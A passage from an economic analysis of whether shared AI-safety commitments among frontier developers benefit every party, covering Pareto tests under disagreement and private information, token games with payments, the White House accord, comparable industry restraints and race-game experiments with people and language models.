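In the bridge example, people disagree about what is desirable as well as about what will happen. Developers could disagree in both ways about a vague capability threshold. Suppose a cautious developer wants the threshold to stop development often, a hasty one wants it to do so rarely, and the text allows either reading. Each thinks its preferred reading has an 80 percent chance of prevailing. If that reading is worth 1 to it, the other reading 0, and no agreement 0.5, each expects 0.8 and signs. If they agreed on the probabilities, their expected payoffs would add up to 1, so they could not both exceed 0.5. Vague wording may therefore make it easier to collect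 signatures. The White House accord leaves room for this because it does not say exactly what an auditor must test, though this does not prove that its signatories read it differently.

Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons for calling one option better. The parties' preferences alone are not reasons, so the observer has to look at why they hold them. If the parties' reasons contradict each other, they give the observer no basis for calling the agreement better. The agreement may still be good, but the observer can't conclude that from their signatures.

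A theorem supports this conclusion. Suppose an observer ranks uncertain prospects by one consistent set of probabilities and utilities, and also follows every preference that all the parties share (the Pareto principle). Mongin showed that if the parties' beliefs and values differ enough, the observer has to copy either the probabilities or the utilities of one party. Under a stronger version of the principle, no such observer can exist. The contradiction disappears if the observer follows a unanimous preference only when the parties also agree on their reasons for it.

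Respect for companies' freedom to bet against each other may be a good reason to permit such a deal, but it doesn't make the deal an improvement.

### Tests that look behind the signatures

Requiring identical beliefs would rule out too much, because people with different beliefs often have good reasons to trade. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) contrasts two deals. In one, Ann bets Bill a dollar that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds and Bill thinks it is one-third, so each expects to gain, but no shared probability would make the bet attractive to both.

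In the other deal, Agnes has an idea for a company that will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance but does not want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it has a 30 percent chance and puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes risks nothing, and Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above one-sixth. The deal spreads risk and does not depend on either of them being wrong, because it would still make sense if they both held Agnes's estimate or many others.

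Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the Pareto test. Everyone affected must prefer the change, and they must all still prefer it under at least one shared belief. The relaxed certificate fails this stricter test. Catch-up passes it in a milder disagreement, in which the leader puts its own odds in a race at 0.70 and the follower puts the leader's odds at 0.60. Both prefer catch-up, and both would still prefer it if they shared either estimate.

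The condition requires only one shared belief, which could be far-fetched. If the shared belief included a rise in survival under the relaxed certificate, the certificate would pass even though both developers know that survival would fall. We could fix this by requiring the shared belief to match the developers' own beliefs wherever those agree.

In the same year, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a more demanding standard. They treat every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable, and call an outcome efficient or inefficient only if it is so under every one of those beliefs. If the certificate instead raised survival to 0.65, and each developer expected its own odds to rise to 0.60, both would sign. Both would also gain if they shared the belief that the odds would stay even, so the certificate passes Gilboa and colleagues' test. Under the first developer's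 belief, however, its rival would get 0.65 × 0.40, or 0.26, and be worse off. An observer who required an improvement under every reasonable belief would therefore reject the certificate.

An outcome can also be inefficient by Brunnermeier and colleagues' standard when the parties refuse to leave it. In the earlier example, each developer expects to win with a probability of 0.80. If they can only make agreements that fix their odds, they reject every division of those odds. But for each weighted average of their beliefs, some division would give both more than the race, so the race is inefficient. That finding could matter to a regulator, but the developers still won't sign.

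All these tests assume that each party has a definite probability for every event, but hardly anyone has one for an AI catastrophe. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that requiring common probabilities may be too narrow for people who do not assign definite probabilities.

### What a developer knows when it signs

Even unanimous beliefs can mislead if each rests on private information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Someone who draws a white ball will think that the other ball is probably black, so that exactly one white ball was drawn. If both people say they believe this, an observer can infer that both drew white and that they are wrong. Likewise, if two developers each find a rare flaw in their own model and assume that the rival's model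 is sound, an auditor who hears from both can infer that both models are flawed. The developers can infer this too once they tell each other what they believe.

In 1983, Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson explained how judging whether an arrangement is efficient depends on when we measure the gains. We can measure them before anyone has private information (*ex ante*), when each party knows only its own (*interim*), or when everything is known (*ex post*).

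Suppose the leader has an unreleased model that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Its chance of winning a race would be 0.90 with a strong model and 0.50 with a weak one, which average 0.70 as before. The leader's race payoff is therefore 0.54 if the model is strong and 0.30 if it is weak, while the follower's is 0.06 or 0.30. A commitment would raise the chance of survival to 0.90 and fix the leader's chance of winning at a single number in both cases.

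| When we measure gains | Odds for the leader at which both developers gain or break even |
|---|---|
| Before the leader tests its model | 0.467 to 0.80 |
| When the leader knows the result and the follower doesn't | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| When both know the result | 0.60 to 0.667 |

Before the test, the leader would accept catch-up, because catch-up is worth 0.45 to it and it expects only 0.42 from a race. If it learns from the test that its model is strong, it refuses, because the race is now worth 0.54. At the interim stage, an improvement has to benefit the leader whichever result it has seen, because otherwise it might refuse.

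As information arrives, improvements become harder to find, so more outcomes count as efficient. If catch-up were the only alternative, the race would be inefficient before the test and efficient afterwards. More generally, if the set of feasible rules stays the same, any rule that is efficient *ex ante* is also efficient at the interim stage, and any one that is efficient at the interim stage is also efficient *ex post*.

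A commitment could avoid the problem by making the odds depend on the test result. An equal slowdown would leave the leader's chances at 0.90 or 0.50, depending on the result, and both developers would gain in either case. But if nobody could check the result, a leader with a weak model would claim to have a strong one. Holmström and Myerson count a rule as feasible only if it gives the parties no reason to lie. Embedded evaluators could make more rules feasible by checking the leader's claim.

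Evaluators could also disrupt a deal that depended on the follower not knowing the leader's result. If the developers fix the leader's odds at 0.70 while only the leader knows its result, both sign. If the evaluators then report that the leader's model is weak, the follower learns that the commitment gives it 0.27, less than the 0.30 it would have had in a race. Developers that want a simple, fixed division therefore have a reason to sign before evaluators report, but Amodei's plan puts the evaluators first.

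### Improvements that need no forecast

An equal slowdown helps both developers whatever their odds, so they don't have to agree on the odds before signing. Safe Pareto improvements extend this idea to cases where nobody knows how the parties would otherwise behave. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a new game in which every player is certain to do at least as well as it would have done in the original.

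In their main example, two countries claim the same desert and leave the decision to expert representatives. Each country can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. A country is always better off with an army, so both raise one, and they go to war if both demand the desert. The countries instead tell their representatives to raise no army, and to treat the outcome where both demand the desert unarmed as if it were as bad as war. The representatives face the same strategic problem as before and should solve it the same way, but a clash now does no harm. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

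The approach can also help someone who sets the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) addresses which of two games an outsider should let two people play when one has several equilibria. A regulator choosing between two procedures for approving models could face the same problem.

Representatives with altered goals are hard to verify because nobody can see what a company's negotiators really want. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, propose a token game instead. The players first promise what they will do in the real game for each pair of symbolic moves, which have no effect by themselves. Each player then secretly writes down a move, and they reveal their moves together. Anyone can check afterwards whether they kept the promise.

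### Chicken with payments

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give one player a third option, which is to concede. The payoffs in their version could describe two developers, a leader and a follower, that plan to launch powerful models at the same time. Daring, or refusing to swerve, means launching regardless, and swerving means waiting for more tests. The follower can also concede by cancelling its model and leasing its computing capacity to the leader.

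| | Follower dares | Follower swerves | Follower concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Leader swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The follower never concedes by default, because it always gets more by swerving. But the two developers get 8 in total if the follower concedes, and at most 6 otherwise.

If each developer expects to dare while the other swerves, each demands at least 5 from an agreement. Together they demand at least 10, which no fixed deal can provide. A token game can satisfy both if it replaces every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5, because this keeps a payoff of 5 the same and raises any lower payoff.

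| Symbolic moves | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game | What the developers have promised to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both launch with probability 5/12, both wait with probability 7/12 |
| Only the leader dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Follower concedes, leader pays it 3 |
| Only the follower dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Follower concedes, leader pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Follower concedes, leader pays it 4 |

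The formula halves the distance between each payoff and 5, the best result that either developer could get by default. Payoffs below 5 rise, and payoffs of 5 stay the same. A developer that is certain of getting 5 by default is therefore indifferent between the default and the token game, and one with any doubt prefers the token game, so the developers don't have to settle whose forecast is right.

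In the token game, both daring must still leave developers worse off than both swerving. Otherwise, they would have no reason to avoid a symbolic collision, and the game would no longer resemble the original.

The payments here depend on the symbolic moves and turn 8 and 0 into whatever pair of payoffs the formula requires, whereas an ordinary side payment buys consent to one particular outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer utility one for one and without limit. This is roughly right for companies that care about profit and have plenty of cash, but wrong for a developer that mainly wants to lead, because no payment makes up for a lost lead.

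### When no safe improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) proved that, without payments, a token game cannot make two players better off if at least two of their possible default payoff pairs are already Pareto-efficient among the pairs achievable in the original game or by lotteries over its outcomes. An efficient pair has to stay as it is, because raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. The token game may only stretch or shift each player's payoff scale, so a player's new payoffs lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. If two payoffs on that line stay the same, they all do.

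Ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, fails for this reason. The pairs (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) are all efficient. Payments don't help either, since each pair already adds up to 6, the most the players can get between them.

If exactly one possible default outcome is efficient, no safe improvement exists when that outcome is neither the best nor the worst default result for either player. The game with the option to concede is a borderline case, in which only (1, 5) is efficient. A payoff of 1 is in the middle of the leader's range, so all the leader's payoffs have to stay the same. The follower could gain only if a collision became less bad for the follower while still giving the leader −9, but only a real collision gives the leader −9. By the 2025 theorem, the game therefore has no safe improvement without payments. If the players could promise to destroy money, a safe improvement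 would exist, but it would benefit only the follower.

Some games need no payments, as in the 2025 paper's example of two countries that dispute part of a seaway. By default, the country that sends its navy while the other negotiates gets 5, and the other gets 0. Neither country would claim the whole seaway by default, but by drawing lots over who claims it, they can raise these payoffs to 5 and 2.

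With payments, safe improvements exist whenever every possible default outcome has a lower total payoff than the highest the players could reach together. In the 2026 paper's computations on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, payments made safe improvements much more common. Payments also made it harder to choose among the improvements, because the players had more money to divide, so developers would still need a bargaining rule.

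### Would developers play the new game like the old one?

The guarantee assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse for them than another, and that they make matching choices in games with the same structure. The token game passes the easiest check, which is to compare the two versions of Chicken at their mixed equilibrium, where each player dares with a fixed probability. That probability is one-sixth in both versions, but each player's expected payoff is 2.67 in the default game and 3.83 in the token game.

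People may not be so consistent. A less damaging collision might embolden executives, much as some drivers take more risks in safer cars. If each developer dares with probability *p*, independently of the other, its expected payoff is 3 − 12*p*² in the original game and 4 − 6*p*² in the token game. If *p* is one-sixth in the original game, it would have to rise to about 0.47 in the token game before developers did worse on average. Developers could therefore become much bolder and still gain on average, but they would no longer be guaranteed to do at least as well as before. Two developers that would both have swerved, for 3 each, might now both dare and get −2 each.

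The 2026 paper's computations rely on the assumption of matching play, so they don't test it. An experiment could test it by having people play pairs of games with the same structure but different stakes.

The formula also needs the developers' true payoffs. If only the developer knows how much a collision would hurt it, it can misstate the harm to get a token game that suits it better. The assumption of matching play covers only the game itself. Before the game starts, developers who expect a collision to hurt less may prepare for one, for instance by announcing launch dates they can't easily withdraw.

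Developers may also worry that agreeing to soften a conflict will make them look weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that compute the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, switch to a better one that both have specified. In the scheduling example, two stubborn programs could switch to slot 3 and get 1 each instead of nothing. Willingness to switch does not hurt a player if rivals treat its program exactly as they would treat the same program without the switch. Under this and similar conditions, each player does at least as well by accepting a switch to the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which here is 1. The result no longer holds if rivals respond to this willingness by demanding more, as companies that have watched each other negotiate for years may well do.

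### What developers would have to promise

The requirements are fairly easy to meet. Before either developer knows the symbolic moves, both must commit to the whole table of results, including the bad ones, and each commitment must be conditional on the other's. They also need a way to reveal their moves at the same time, such as sealed envelopes or a cryptographic equivalent, and a source of random numbers that neither controls.

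Making the developers carry out the result is harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts could enforce the promises, or that the developers would keep them to protect their reputations. Both methods work only if someone can detect a breach. A public launch is visible, but a developer that has agreed to cancel a model could keep training it in secret, so evaluators would need access to its computing capacity. Competition law is also an obstacle, as it is for ordinary side payments.

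The promise to draw lots after a symbolic collision is the most troubling, since it commits two developers to a 5/12 chance of a real one. No court is likely to order that. The developers could instead promise to wait and give up 5 units each, which also leaves them with −2. The money has to go to something neither values, or they would lose less from the collision than the formula requires.

The 2026 paper describes a way to use such money that works even in ordinary Chicken. The developers sell an outside investor a security that pays 24 if both make the daring move and nothing otherwise. They then make their moves symbolically, choose a real outcome with a total payoff of 6, and use payments to give each developer what it would have had by default. If both dare, for example, they actually wait, pay the investor 24, and end up with −9 each. An investor who expects each to dare with probability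 one-sixth would pay up to 24/36, or 0.67, for the security. The developers share this price, which raises their combined expected payoff from 5.33 to 6. The investor must have no influence on how they play, and the price must stay secret until afterwards, because each developer could infer from it how likely the other is to dare.

A developer can promise only as much money as it has. If a real collision would ruin the developer, the payment has to be large enough to ruin it too, and its creditors would probably contest the payment in court.

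## What signatures, markets and experiments show about who gains

The payoffs in the two-developer example are invented, and outsiders cannot look up the real ones. But outsiders can see who signs a commitment, what happens to firms when a whole industry accepts the same restraint, and how people behave in simplified races where an experimenter sets the payoffs.

### From signing to gaining

A developer's signature is good evidence that it gains from a commitment, or at least doesn't lose, if it understood the terms, meant to keep them, and refusing would have left it with the default. Even then, we can't tell from the signature how large the gain is or whether it is larger than a rival's.

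A company that refuses to sign an accord often can't restore the situation that existed before it, because the other companies may sign anyway. Suppose each of six companies loses 2 units by signing an accord that brings no benefits, but a company that alone refuses loses 5, because customers and politicians consider it reckless. If the other five are signing, each company prefers to lose 2 rather than 5. All six therefore sign, and each ends up worse off than if nobody had proposed the accord.

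A company may also sign for a benefit that does not depend on complying. In the two-developer example, a leader pause leaves the leader 0.04 worse off than a race. If the government's goodwill is worth more than that, the leader signs even though the pause itself hurts it. If it expects nobody to check, it can sign and keep racing. If a company already does everything the terms require, it gives up nothing by signing, so its signature is hardly any evidence of how it values restraint.

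All these motives could have influenced the companies that signed the White House accord. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A company that expects a law has a reason to help write the standards it may be based on. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. Business Standard adds that developers already evaluate their own models, attack them to find weaknesses and publish safety assessments. The signatures therefore show little more than that each company preferred to sign.

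Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists people who attended the White House meeting but did not sign, including the chief executives of Microsoft and chip maker AMD. Their companies may have expected to lose from the accord, thought its terms were meant for others, or expected to gain without signing. Jennifer Nash, writing about the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that firms can get many of an association's benefits, such as lobbying, without joining. Safety is also such a benefit. If audits at six companies raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 0.60 to 0.70, a seventh company gets the same protection without paying an auditor.

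An action that burdens a signatory and that outsiders can check is better evidence than a signature. If a signatory hires an external auditor only because of the accord, and gives the auditor access that it used to refuse, it has at least accepted some expense and scrutiny.

### Conditions in developers' own policies

Developers also publish policies that depend on what their rivals do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. The company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

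That condition fits the two-developer example, where the leader refuses to pause alone because it needs to keep at least 63 percent of its odds and would keep only 57 percent. A leader so far ahead that a pause lowered its odds from 0.95 to 0.85 would keep 89 percent, so it would pause.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

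If OpenAI means what its clause says, it prefers to keep its safeguards as long as its rivals keep theirs, as a developer would in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would want to loosen its safeguards even if its rivals kept theirs. But a developer in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could publish the same clause to deter rivals from cutting corners first, so the clause does not show which game OpenAI thinks it is in.

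Neither policy shows whether the company that wrote it would gain from a shared commitment. Anthropic's condition concerns pausing alone, and a company that refuses to do that may still welcome a pause by everyone. The policies do suggest that, without a shared commitment, a company may not keep its current safeguards if a rival drops its own. A forecast that assumes those safeguards stay in place will overestimate safety without a shared commitment, and so underestimate the commitment's value.

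### Joint restraints in other industries

**Cigarette advertising.** In 1970 Congress banned cigarette commercials from American television and radio, starting in 1971. The manufacturers had reasons to welcome a ban that applied to all of them. From 1968 to 1970, a rule requiring broadcasters to air both sides of a controversy meant that they also had to carry anti-smoking commercials. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, cigarette consumption per person fell by 2.6 percent a year in that period, compared with 1.6 percent over the seven years from 1964. The manufacturers kept increasing their advertising to compete for shares of the shrinking market, and none could safely stop alone. A ban would make them all stop, and would also end the broadcasters' duty to carry anti-smoking commercials.

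In *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, Eckard (1991) treated the ban as a quasi-experiment and compared several indicators of competition before and after it. He found that the ban reduced competition and that the industry's profits rose. Evidence on profits from tobacco companies' share prices is mixed. A 1988 study by Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin found a gain, but studies from 1991 and 1999 did not.

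Total profits can rise without every manufacturer gaining. An advertising ban can hurt new brands more because they need advertising to get noticed, while well-known brands can rely on their reputation for years. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* reports that Quebec's ban on advertising to children shifted market share from newer cereal brands to older, better-known ones. The cigarette ban may likewise have benefited the industry as a whole while favouring established brands, so the evidence does not establish that every firm gained.

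The shift is the most useful part of this comparison for AI. A uniform limit on something that followers need in order to catch up, such as large training runs, could protect the leader in the same way. Developers might also get around such a limit by moving their spending to something it doesn't cover. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) documents that cigarette companies did this by moving their spending from broadcasting to print. The possible gain in profit applies less well to AI. The 1999 study found that cigarette advertising had no significant effect on total demand, so the companies could cut it together without losing sales, whereas developers that slow down together give up better products that customers would have paid for.

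**Cotton dust.** In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration tightened its limits on cotton dust in textile mills, and in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld them. Economists tried to find out who would gain by means of event studies, which measure how share prices respond to news. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. On the day of the news, the abnormal return is

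*R* − (*a* + *b* × *R*ₘ),

where *R* is the return on the company's shares, *R*ₘ is the return on the market, and *a* and *b* come from the earlier estimate. If the news was a surprise, the abnormal return reflects investors' view of what it does to the company's profits.

A rule that costs small firms more per unit of output than large ones can drive some small firms out and leave the survivors better off. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that firms may want regulation for this reason, and found that larger cotton firms had an advantage under the dust standard. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, found no such advantage. No single event in their study had a significant effect on share prices, but the events together suggested that investors expected the standard to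 harm the industry or leave it unaffected.

Investors can also be wrong about what a safety rule will cost. Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, concluded that the cotton dust standard improved workers' health at a much lower cost than expected. If investors had shared the original cost estimates, share prices would have overstated the harm to firms. The same could happen with AI audits, whose costs nobody knows yet. But the cotton mills were complying with a law, so their experience is weak evidence about voluntary commitments.

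The American chemical industry's trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of the industry (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Its members agreed to follow codes of environmental management. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tests two predictions about the programme. Supporters of self-regulation expected shared norms to lead members to pollute less. Critics expected members to take the credit and do little, because the programme had no explicit sanctions.

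The results supported the critics. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful industry body, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In some later estimates, participants' toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to non-participants', while the average for all plants was falling by 6 percent a year.

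These studies measured pollution, not profit, so they don't show whether all firms gained or some gained at others' expense. They are relevant to whether firms that sign a commitment go on to comply with it. Lenox names three problems: adverse selection, where the firms that join are the ones with most to hide; moral hazard, where firms relax once they have joined; and free riding, where firms leave the effort to others and share in the industry's better reputation.

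Of the three cases, this one is most like the White House accord, which is also voluntary and has no penalties. A developer with weak controls could gain most by signing, since it would appear on the same list as more careful rivals. But the accord provides for external auditors, and six companies are easier to monitor than a whole chemical industry.

### What share prices could show about AI developers

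An event study could not easily measure the accord's effect on share prices. Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have listed shares, but their prices reflect many other businesses. If frontier models account for a tenth of a company's value and a commitment makes that part worth 5 percent less, the share price should fall by 0.5 percent, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary day's movement. News of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies also came out the day after the signing, so its effect on prices could be mistaken for the accord's.

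A more basic problem is that the method subtracts the movement of the whole market. Suppose a catastrophe would ruin every company, investors believe the numbers in the two-developer example, and share prices are proportional to expected payoffs. If catch-up raises the chance of survival from 0.60 to 0.90, the whole market rises by 50 percent. The leader's shares rise by 7 percent (from 0.42 to 0.45) and the follower's by 150 percent (from 0.18 to 0.45).

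Relative to the market, the leader is then down 29 percent and the follower up 67 percent. An economist would report that the commitment shifted value from the leader to the follower, even though both gained. Subtracting the market's movement removes the shared gain in safety and leaves only the change in competitive position. The cotton studies avoided this problem because cleaner air in textile mills does not move the whole stock market.

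Raw changes in share prices would include the gain in safety, but also the effects of everything else that happened that day. They would still measure only what the commitment is worth to shareholders.

### A race game with people

In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and so can say which outcomes are improvements. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and had each play a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

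Each player also earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could lose all their points to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The table shows expected points for players who make the same choice in every round, and the share of Safe choices participants made from the second round on.

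| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe | Actual share of Safe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 | 36.0% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 | 44.2% |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 | 43.6% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a binding promise to play Safe would make both players worse off than racing. The break-even point is about 13 percent. In the other two treatments, the promise would be a large Pareto improvement over both players always choosing Unsafe.

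But it would need enforcement. If one player always chooses Safe, the other can win a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe once. Even in the 90 percent treatment, that player's risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so they can expect about 99 points instead of 59. The rival's expected score drops to 8.6.

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 participants, who chose Safe 42 percent of the time. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found practically no difference. People chose Safe less often at 10 percent, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers added that treatment after seeing the first results and recruited a rather different group, in which 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference in Safe choices is not statistically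 significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. There is less support for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and its rival Safe, the estimate has the opposite sign. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as cause and effect.

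If companies respond to each other as these people did, one developer's visible breach could quickly lead others to breach too. OpenAI's clause about rivals' safeguards would then be a fairly realistic description of how developers behave. But companies have boards and lawyers, and billions of dollars at stake, while the participants were playing for a bonus of at most £5.

In the experiment, every 100 points were worth £2, so the experimenter can add up two players' earnings, although the total measures money rather than welfare. When one player chooses Unsafe once in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player gains about 40 points, the rival loses about 50, and the pair is about 10 points worse off. Nobody can do the same sum for two developers, because no experimenter has set what leading the field or avoiding a catastrophe is worth to each of them.

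The game also leaves out the main reason for a shared safety commitment, because one player's unsafe choices never endanger the other and the loser of the race faces no risk. No treatment offered the players a commitment to sign. An experiment on who gains from commitments would need a hazard that affects both players, a head start for one of them, and an agreement that each could accept or refuse.

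### The same game with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the people in the original experiment (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Safe 44 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for GPT-5-nano, 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 67 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 46 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 17 to 27 percent.

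The models also reacted differently to risk. Gemini-3-Flash never chose Safe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but chose it 28 percent of the time when the maximum was 60 percent and 46 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose Safe between 85 and 88 percent of the time at all three levels. Individual people varied far more than copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two.

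Changing a model's instructions could matter more than the payoffs. For the models tested this way, replacing a description of a very cautious executive with one of a very risk-seeking executive raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with a smaller model that was not among the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. If a player cannot work out its payoffs, its choices reveal little about which outcome is better for it. Even a model that understood the game perfectly would be playing for points in a role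 assigned by the prompt, so its choices would not show whether the company that built it stands to gain from a real commitment.

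## Customers, entrants and the public outside the agreement

Most of the people a commitment affects never sign it. They include customers, start-ups that want to enter the market, developers that decline to join, and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. A commitment can be a Pareto improvement for the developers that sign it and still leave some of these people worse off.

### What a price cartel does

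Suppose two developers sell subscriptions to 100 million people at $20 a month, and each subscriber costs $15 a month to serve. The developers agree to charge $25, and 10 million subscribers leave. Profits rise from $500 million a month to $900 million, which the developers split evenly. The 90 million subscribers who stay pay $450 million more a month. Those who leave valued it at between $20 and $25, so they lose about $2.50 each, or $25 million in total.

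The cartel is a strict Pareto improvement for the two developers. But their customers lose $475 million a month, more than the $400 million the developers gain, so the cartel fails even Kaldor's test once customers are included.

A joint slowdown can hurt customers much as a cartel does, because developers that have agreed to hold back no longer have to outdo each other. Unlike a cartel, it may also protect customers from a catastrophe. A commitment that every developer welcomes could be a safety measure, a cartel or both.

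### The test with outsiders included

In the two-developer example, audits only and an equal slowdown both improve on the race. The table shows how five outsiders might fare. Each row has its own unit, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Outsider | Race | Audits only | Equal slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical customer | 60 | 68 | 72 |
| Patient waiting for a new drug | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
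| Entrant that has to pay for audits | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| Foreign developer that doesn't sign | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Person who doesn't use AI | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The chances of avoiding a catastrophe are again 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and all the figures here are invented. The customer values AI services at 100 in a race, at 97 with audits, which raise prices slightly, and at 80 in a slowdown, which delays better models. The patient has a 50 percent chance of getting an AI-designed drug in time, or 30 percent in a slowdown. The entrant would earn $50 million a year but would have to spend $20 million on audits under either commitment. The foreign developer earns $2 billion a year, or $3 billion if the others slow down and some of their customers switch to it. The last person cares only about avoiding a catastrophe.

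Audits only fails the test because the entrant loses. The slowdown fails because the entrant and the patient both lose.

A customer who considers only the value of AI services would accept the slowdown if it preserved at least two-thirds of that value. This is the same condition as a developer's, with the value of AI services in place of the odds of leading. If the customer also considers staying alive, and AI services make up only a tenth of what a catastrophe would take away, the customer gains from the slowdown even if it removes the services completely.

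The entrant would accept audits only if they cost it no more than about $7 million a year. Somebody could therefore make the commitment benefit the entrant by paying the other $13 million or by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, takes the second approach. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An entrant below that threshold pays nothing, but will face the full cost if it grows past it.

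The foreign developer gains from the slowdown because the world is safer and its rivals are slower. But the slowdown reduces the risk less if that developer is close enough to the frontier to cause a catastrophe itself. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises only to 0.75, for example, each signatory has to keep 80 percent of its chance of leading, instead of two-thirds, to benefit. Non-signing laboratories that learn from the signatories' releases may lose because they would have less to copy.

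Strict Pareto improvements become rarer as the test includes more people, because each of them might object. Among billions of people, a slowdown will almost always hurt someone, such as a patient who can't wait for a delayed treatment or a start-up that can't afford the added costs. Ending a slowdown already in force would also hurt somebody. When everyone is included, almost no change passes the Pareto test, so the test favours whatever the default happens to be.

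### Gains that developers ignore

Counting outsiders can also make a commitment an improvement when developers have no reason to sign it. In the earlier case of extreme enmity (*e* = 1), a commitment with survival at 0.90 and the leader's odds at 0.633 leaves both developers just as well off as in a race, but it raises the public's chance of escaping a catastrophe from 0.60 to 0.90. The commitment is therefore a Pareto improvement once the public is counted, and the race is no longer efficient, as it was when only the two developers counted.

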